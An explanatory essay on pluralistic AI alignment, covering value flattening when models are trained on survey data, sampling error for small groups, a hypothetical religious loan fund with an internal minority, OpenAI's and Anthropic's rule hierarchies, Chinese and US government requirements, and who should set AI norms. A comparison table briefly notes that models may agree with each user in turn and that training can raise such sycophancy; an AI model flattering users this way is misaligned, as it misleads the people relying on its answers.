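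Training can also cause flattening. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, then asked them to answer as particular people, such as a female teacher from China. Training brought every model's answers closer to those of real respondents, but it also made the answers they gave as people from different countries much more similar to each other. Real respondents scored 37.9 for diversity, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards.

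The trained models had mostly learned to repeat a few safe answers. People used an average of 3.6 answer options per question, compared with 2.1 to 2.7 for the original models and 1.1 to 1.7 for the trained ones. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models always answered "do not trust very much", although 54% of people had said they trust them somewhat. For one Nigerian profile, training worsened the match with people's answers in every model family.

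The diversity measure compares individuals from different countries, so it mixes differences between countries with disagreement between individuals. If two countries were both split 50 to 50 on a question, a model that always gave the same answer would lose all the measured diversity without erasing any difference between the countries. The evidence that the models lost variety is strong, but this measure can't show how much of the lost variety was cultural.

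Predicting individuals and matching a population can also require different behaviour. Suppose 60% of a group would buy an electric car, and a model knows nothing else about them. If it always predicts "buy", it is right about 60% of individuals but wrongly predicts that the whole group would buy one. If it answers "buy" 60% of the time at random, it matches the group's split but is right about only 52% of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). *Using LLMs to Model the Beliefs and Preferences of Targeted Populations* (2024) examined how this trade-off depends on temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more or less random. The models it studied were trained to stand in for respondents to a survey about electric cars.

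Training on each group's full spread of answers can avoid this flattening. In the SubPOP experiments, it made a model better at distinguishing levels of education.

Agarwal and colleagues asked PLURAL's 176 evaluators which response was more typical of their country's values, not which they agreed with or would rather receive, so an exaggerated national stereotype could win. The researchers also chose the 36 prompts on which the two models' scores differed most, so users would probably notice less difference in everyday use.

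### Smaller groups mean less certainty

A developer who divides the same sample into smaller groups knows less about each one. If a random sample of n people answers a yes-or-no question, and a share p says yes, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The margin is widest when opinion is evenly divided. For p = 0.5:

| People in the group | Margin of error (percentage points) | Likely range for the true share | Margin for the difference between two such groups |
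|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | 47% to 53% | ±4.4 |
| 100 | ±9.8 | 40% to 60% | ±13.9 |
| 25 | ±19.6 | 30% to 70% | ±27.7 |

A sample of 1,000 people can describe a whole country's opinion fairly well. If the developer splits it into ten equal groups, two groups have to differ by about 14 percentage points before the difference is clearly more than chance. Keeping the full sample's margin of error for every group would take 10,000 people.

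These limits affect several of the studies above. Ali and colleagues had 748 White raters and 138 Black raters, so the margin of error for a single yes-or-no question would be 3.6 points for White raters and 8.3 points for Black raters. If Black raters were as likely to be conservative as the full sample, the study had about 26 Black conservatives, too few to say much about their views. Each person rated five responses, but five ratings from one person reveal less about a group than one rating from each of five people.

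PLURAL's 100 respondents per country closely match the population's age, sex and education, but the margin of error on any one question is still nearly 10 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on 20 people per country, which gives a margin of about 22 points.

A small sample can also give a model the wrong target. Zhao and colleagues used a question for a group only if more than 30 of its members had answered it. Large groups, such as women, should easily pass this threshold. But if a whole group is split 55 to 45, the minority's answer will come out ahead in about 29% of random samples of 31 people. A model trained on such a sample would learn to argue for that answer as if it were the group's.

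The formula accounts only for random sampling error. It doesn't correct for any differences between online volunteers and the rest of their group, and adding more volunteers of the same kind wouldn't either.

### The gains and costs of each target

| | General alignment | Targeted alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Main gain | One model and one set of judgments can serve everyone, which works well when people largely agree | The model gives the group's most common answer more often: 47% of the time after DPO, up from 40%, across 13 US groups |
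| Who may lose out | Groups whose preferences differ from the majority's | Members who disagree with their group, and people who fit none of the groups |
| Differences between groups | A single shared answer can't reflect them | Models can reflect them, but may also flatten or exaggerate them |
| Sycophancy | Models may agree with each user in turn | Training can raise some kinds of sycophancy and lower others, depending on the group |
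| People needed for a margin of about 3 points | About 1,000 in total | About 1,000 in each group |
| What a good average score can hide | A poor fit for some groups | Unequal gains between groups, and lost disagreement within them |

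## What should give way when fairness, norms and morality conflict, and who decides?

Suppose a religious community of 1,000 adults runs a fund that everyone pays into and that lends members money without interest. By custom, the fifty members who married outside the faith do not apply, although the fund's written rules do not mention marriage. The community wants a chatbot that follows its norms, and one of the fifty asks it whether to apply for a loan.

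Choosing the community as the reference population doesn't settle the question, because the custom burdens some members far more than others. Philosophers call people like the fifty an internal minority.

### What each framing recommends

On the fairness framing, the answer depends on how the developer weighs the two groups. Here are three possible replies, with invented values between 0 and 1:

| Reply | Value to the 950 | Value to the 50 | Average | Nash product | Worst-off group |
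|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the member not to apply | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.1 |
| Explains both the custom and the written rules | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| Encourages an application and leaves out the custom | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.4 |

Telling the member not to apply ranks highest under the average, and under the Nash product when each group counts in proportion to its size. Explaining the custom and the rules ranks highest only under maximin. The fifty are too few to change the first two results, since they would have to make up more than 14% of the community to change the result under the average and more than 6% to change it under the Nash product. Maximin protects them however few they are, but only if the developer knows that they are a group. A survey that sorted members by age and sex would not reveal that they were worse off.

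Under the norms framing, the answer depends on what members privately think. Suppose 900 members believe that the others expect the fifty to stay away, but only 350 think the fifty should. A chatbot that reported both numbers might weaken the custom, as on the suburban street with the mown lawns. If 900 members privately approved of the custom, Bicchieri's account of norms would offer no reason to object. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal would still offer one, because they want everyone an AI system affects to help negotiate its standards, and this custom affects the fifty most.

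Philosophers disagree about how far a community may restrict its own members. Will Kymlicka generally defends protections that a group claims against the wider society, such as support for its language, but not restrictions on the group's own members. Chandran Kukathas would let communities run their own affairs as long as members are free to leave. Susan Moller Okin objected that people who leave can lose their family and livelihood, and that the members a community treats worst are often the least able to go. Kukathas could accept the custom if the fifty were free to leave, but Okin would want to know what they would lose by leaving.

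The wider public's view matters in different ways for fairness, norms and morality. Fairness calculations include outsiders if the decision affects them, for example if their taxes help pay for the loans. Outsiders' expectations are not part of the community's norm, though they may shape the law the fund must obey. On the moral question, a national majority can be as wrong as a local one. The public's best claim is to help set rules that apply equally to every community.

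Much of the conflict disappears if the chatbot describes the custom without enforcing it. A member who hears about both the custom and the written rules can decide what to do. The conflict returns if the community uses the same model to screen applications, because the model then has to accept or reject them. In that case the custom should give way, since the fifty pay into the fund like everyone else and the other members lose little if a few more people can borrow. The answer would be less clear for a norm about who may lead prayers, because changing it would change the religious practice itself.

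### How developers draw the line

The common compromise is to set a minimum standard, like the one based on human rights, and let groups differ above it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does this by sorting instructions into five levels of authority:

| Level | What it contains | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Mostly bans, such as those on contributing to catastrophic risks, physical harm or law-breaking | Nobody |
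| System | Rules that OpenAI can vary, for example by product or the user's age | OpenAI |
| Developer | Instructions from whoever builds a product on the model | OpenAI, through the levels above |
| User | Users' requests, and defaults such as neutrality on moral questions | Developers; users can also change the defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults such as not swearing | Developers and users, even by implication |

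The religious community would count as a developer, which gives it a lot of freedom. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI treats a neutral answer as a mistake, though it acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. The community could probably have its chatbot defend the custom in the same way.

It is less clear whether the community could use the model to reject applications from the fifty. The root-level rules forbid helping to break the law. OpenAI also promises not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion", but it isn't obvious that one small loan fund would count.

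OpenAI sets a stricter rule for its own product, ChatGPT. Adapting ChatGPT to a region may change only the guidelines, unless local law requires further changes. Neutrality on moral questions ranks one level above the guidelines, so a version for a conservative country should still present several views on euthanasia by default.

The Model Spec also has an example about jirgas, councils of elders that settle disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value jirgas and mentions that some of their rulings have drawn criticism for conflicting with national law or human rights standards. OpenAI considers an answer judgmental if it recommends replacing jirgas with modern courts. But it wants the model to say clearly that fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong.

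These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, which mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and how a model describes its own limits. OpenAI announced no change to the five levels.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) relies more on the model's judgment. It lists seven hard constraints that no business or user can remove, covering dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, attacks on power grids and illegitimate seizures of extreme power. Within Anthropic's limits, a business can adapt the model, and users can adapt it further if the business allows. Some rules protect users from the business. For example, Claude should not help a business discriminate illegally against its users, and should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

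None of the hard constraints concerns discrimination. Equal treatment, the protection of vulnerable groups and people's right to self-determination are on a longer, unranked list of values for Claude to weigh. If the loan custom were illegal, Claude should refuse to enforce it. If it were legal, as it might be where discrimination law exempts religious bodies, the outcome would depend on how Claude weighed those values.

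Both companies' firmest rules therefore deal mainly with catastrophes and crimes. A legal custom that disadvantages an internal minority usually meets the minimum these rules set, so they give the fifty little reliable protection. Both companies also acknowledge that their models do not always follow the documents.

### Who writes the minimum, and is it neutral?

Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote these rules. OpenAI has consulted the public about parts of the Model Spec, but its staff made the final decisions. Anthropic credits its employees, some outsiders and several Claude models with contributing to its constitution. The blogger thezvi objects in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic does not specify who must approve changes to the document, but also thinks it is much too early to make it hard to amend.

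The companies' own interests also affect the rules. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its aims for its models' behaviour. Anthropic tells Claude to weigh reputational, legal, political and financial harm to Anthropic. A community whose customs attract bad publicity may therefore get less freedom than one whose equally harmful customs go unnoticed.

Neither minimum is neutral between all moral outlooks. Askell and Carlsmith admit this about theirs, and aim for judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". OpenAI's Model Spec tells the model to present the considerations on euthanasia by default, without taking a side. Someone who believes that euthanasia is murder would object that this treats a grave wrong as an open question. The Model Spec does take a side on slavery, which most people today agree about, unlike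 euthanasia.

A minimum set of rules that every outlook accepted would forbid almost nothing, so complete neutrality is a poor test. A better test is whether people can read the rules, understand the reasons for them and help change them. Both companies have published their rules and explained many of them. Commentary in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* credits Anthropic with unusual openness, but adds that its transparency could have been more meaningful. The companies do worst at letting people help change the rules, because neither gives the public a binding vote.

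### When governments choose

China's government sets its own minimum requirements for generative AI through interim measures, which took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. They must also prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, sex, age and other traits.

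A technical standard from 2024 turned these duties into tests. A provider needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those tested. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and customs, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those tested. The limit on refusals prevents a provider from complying by having its model avoid politics. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

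The United States has instead used its power as a customer. In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the order is meant to keep out models with "ideological biases or social agendas", including diversity, equity and inclusion.

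Under the order, models should prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty when information is incomplete. They must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas" (quoted in Government Executive, 2025). A model may still give a partisan answer if the user asks for one.

The White House budget office (OMB) memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to put these principles into their purchasing rules. Agencies also had to give staff a way to report outputs that violate them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise.

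The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that included the principles. In August 2026, four civil liberties groups, including EPIC, called the principles ill-defined and asked the agency to remove them (EPIC, 2026). Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had major objections to the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

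The agency then issued a revised clause with some of the changes industry groups had requested. It took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). That month the Pentagon also sent its purchasing officials guidance on the order's two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Agencies were therefore still putting the order into practice in late 2026.

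A government can reasonably decide what it buys, and few people want a model that distorts history. But someone has to judge what counts as neutral, and the order singles out one set of ideas as a dogma. If a chatbot told one of the fifty that the loan custom treats them unequally, officials might disagree about whether that was accurate or a social agenda.

The American order is also much narrower than the Chinese measures. It covers only federal purchases, so companies can still sell other models to everyone else. But a company might find it easier to change one model for all its customers than to maintain two.

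### Models built for a country or region

Public institutions can also build their own models. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Its developers wrote a Swiss AI Charter that draws on national traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building and multilingualism, and used it to train the model's answers to contested questions. In Southeast Asia, the national programme AI Singapore develops SEA-LION, a family of open models for the region's languages.

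A public model can serve people whom large companies neglect, and its developers can be accountable to local institutions. But it needs a rule for resolving disagreements within the country. A charter based on consensus might suit most Swiss people and still give little weight to a small religious minority.

Local developers also sometimes start from models built elsewhere. Recent versions of SEA-LION build on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, so they may inherit some of those models' values. The PLURAL experiments suggest that further training might not remove these values, since models trained on different countries' data stayed close to one another. Building a model locally therefore doesn't show that its answers reflect local values.

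### Do developers share the public's priorities?

The minimum standards would be less controversial if the people who write them wanted the same things as everyone else. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared the priorities of people who work on AI with those of the public in the United States. The results cover 516 people in a sample matched to the census, 607 crowdworkers and 140 people who worked on AI, after inattentive participants were removed.

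Participants chose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. They also rated values in particular cases, such as a bank predicting who will repay a loan, and chose between values that conflicted.

In the representative sample, 76% put safety among their top five values, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. AI practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. When fairness conflicted with performance, the public was almost evenly split, while practitioners were more likely to choose fairness. But in the particular cases, practitioners rated most of the values as somewhat less important than the public did.

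Among the practitioners, 52% leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the representative sample, and this explained about 27% of the difference in the two groups' views of fairness. The practitioners also gave lower ratings overall, and about 15% of that gap came from their group having fewer women and far fewer Black people. Hiring more representative staff would probably narrow these gaps but not close them.

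The study is now mainly of historical interest. It predates ChatGPT, and its questions were about systems that make predictions or recommendations. Most of the practitioners answered an open call on Twitter, and the rest worked at one large technology company, so they may differ from the people who write rules for chatbots today.

The results give some support to the complaint that AI developers lean further left than the public. But the public was divided over fairness, so the results don't support treating it as united in opposing the developers' views.

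Jakesch and colleagues, like Gabriel, do not treat a majority's view as proof of what is right. They suggest asking practitioners to justify decisions that go against widely held preferences. A company could give such a justification whenever it revised its minimum standard. The company would still make the final decision, but the public would have a stated reason to challenge.

### Who should decide?

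Jakesch and colleagues asked people what they value in AI, not who should be in charge of it. A survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute came closer to the second question. Nearly nine in ten UK residents thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. This is good evidence that people want public control over safety, but not that they want officials to choose a chatbot's moral outlook.

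Elected governments have a strong claim to set the minimum. Voters can remove them, courts can overrule them, and they already define illegal discrimination, a definition Anthropic's rules rely on. But a ruling party might write its own opinions into every model, and the claim is much weaker in countries where voters can't remove the government.

Companies understand their models best and can correct a harmful rule quickly. Where a government persecutes a minority, a company's minimum standards may protect people whom the law doesn't. OpenAI, for example, rules out the use of its models for persecution or mass surveillance. OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages, the instructions it adds to conversations, to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity on purpose. But the public didn't choose these companies to make such decisions, and users can't easily check whether the companies keep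 their promises.

Communities know their own customs best, but their leaders may not speak for all their members. The fifty would have good reason to distrust a chatbot if the other 950 had written its instructions without them. A community's claim to decide is stronger when its internal minorities help write the instructions and every member can read them.

Letting users choose among models avoids the need for everyone to agree. OpenAI partly relies on this when it gives developers broad freedom, because it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules on users to lose out to competitors. This works reasonably well for someone who wants advice and can switch to another chatbot, but it doesn't help a loan applicant, because the lender chooses the model.

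Choice could also deepen divisions if people pick models that agree with them and hear less from everyone else. The simulation by Tomašev and colleagues shows one way this could happen. The chance that a person uses an assistant is

e^(−γ × d²)

where d is the distance between the person's values and the assistant's picture of them, and γ sets how quickly trust falls as that distance grows. The formula takes no account of how well those values suit the person's circumstances. A person and an assistant can therefore drift out of touch together while the person goes on trusting it, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "trust trap". This follows from how they designed the simulation, and real users might abandon an assistant after enough bad advice.

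The opposite worry is that a single model would impose one culture on everyone, especially since models already vary less than people do. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. A single model could push everyone in the same direction, and separate models could push groups further apart.

A minimum standard could reduce both risks by requiring every community's model to describe other groups' views fairly when asked. OpenAI's models already argue for almost any side on request by default, but a developer can override this. If the standard required this behavior, a community could have its own model and its members could still use it to learn about other views.

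Who should decide also depends on who bears the consequences. Users can reasonably choose the outlook behind advice about their own lives, and a community can choose how its chatbot explains its customs. When a model makes decisions about other people, such as who gets a loan, public law should set the limits. Where the law leaves people like the fifty unprotected, the company's minimum should protect them. That would require firmer rules on discrimination than OpenAI and Anthropic now have.
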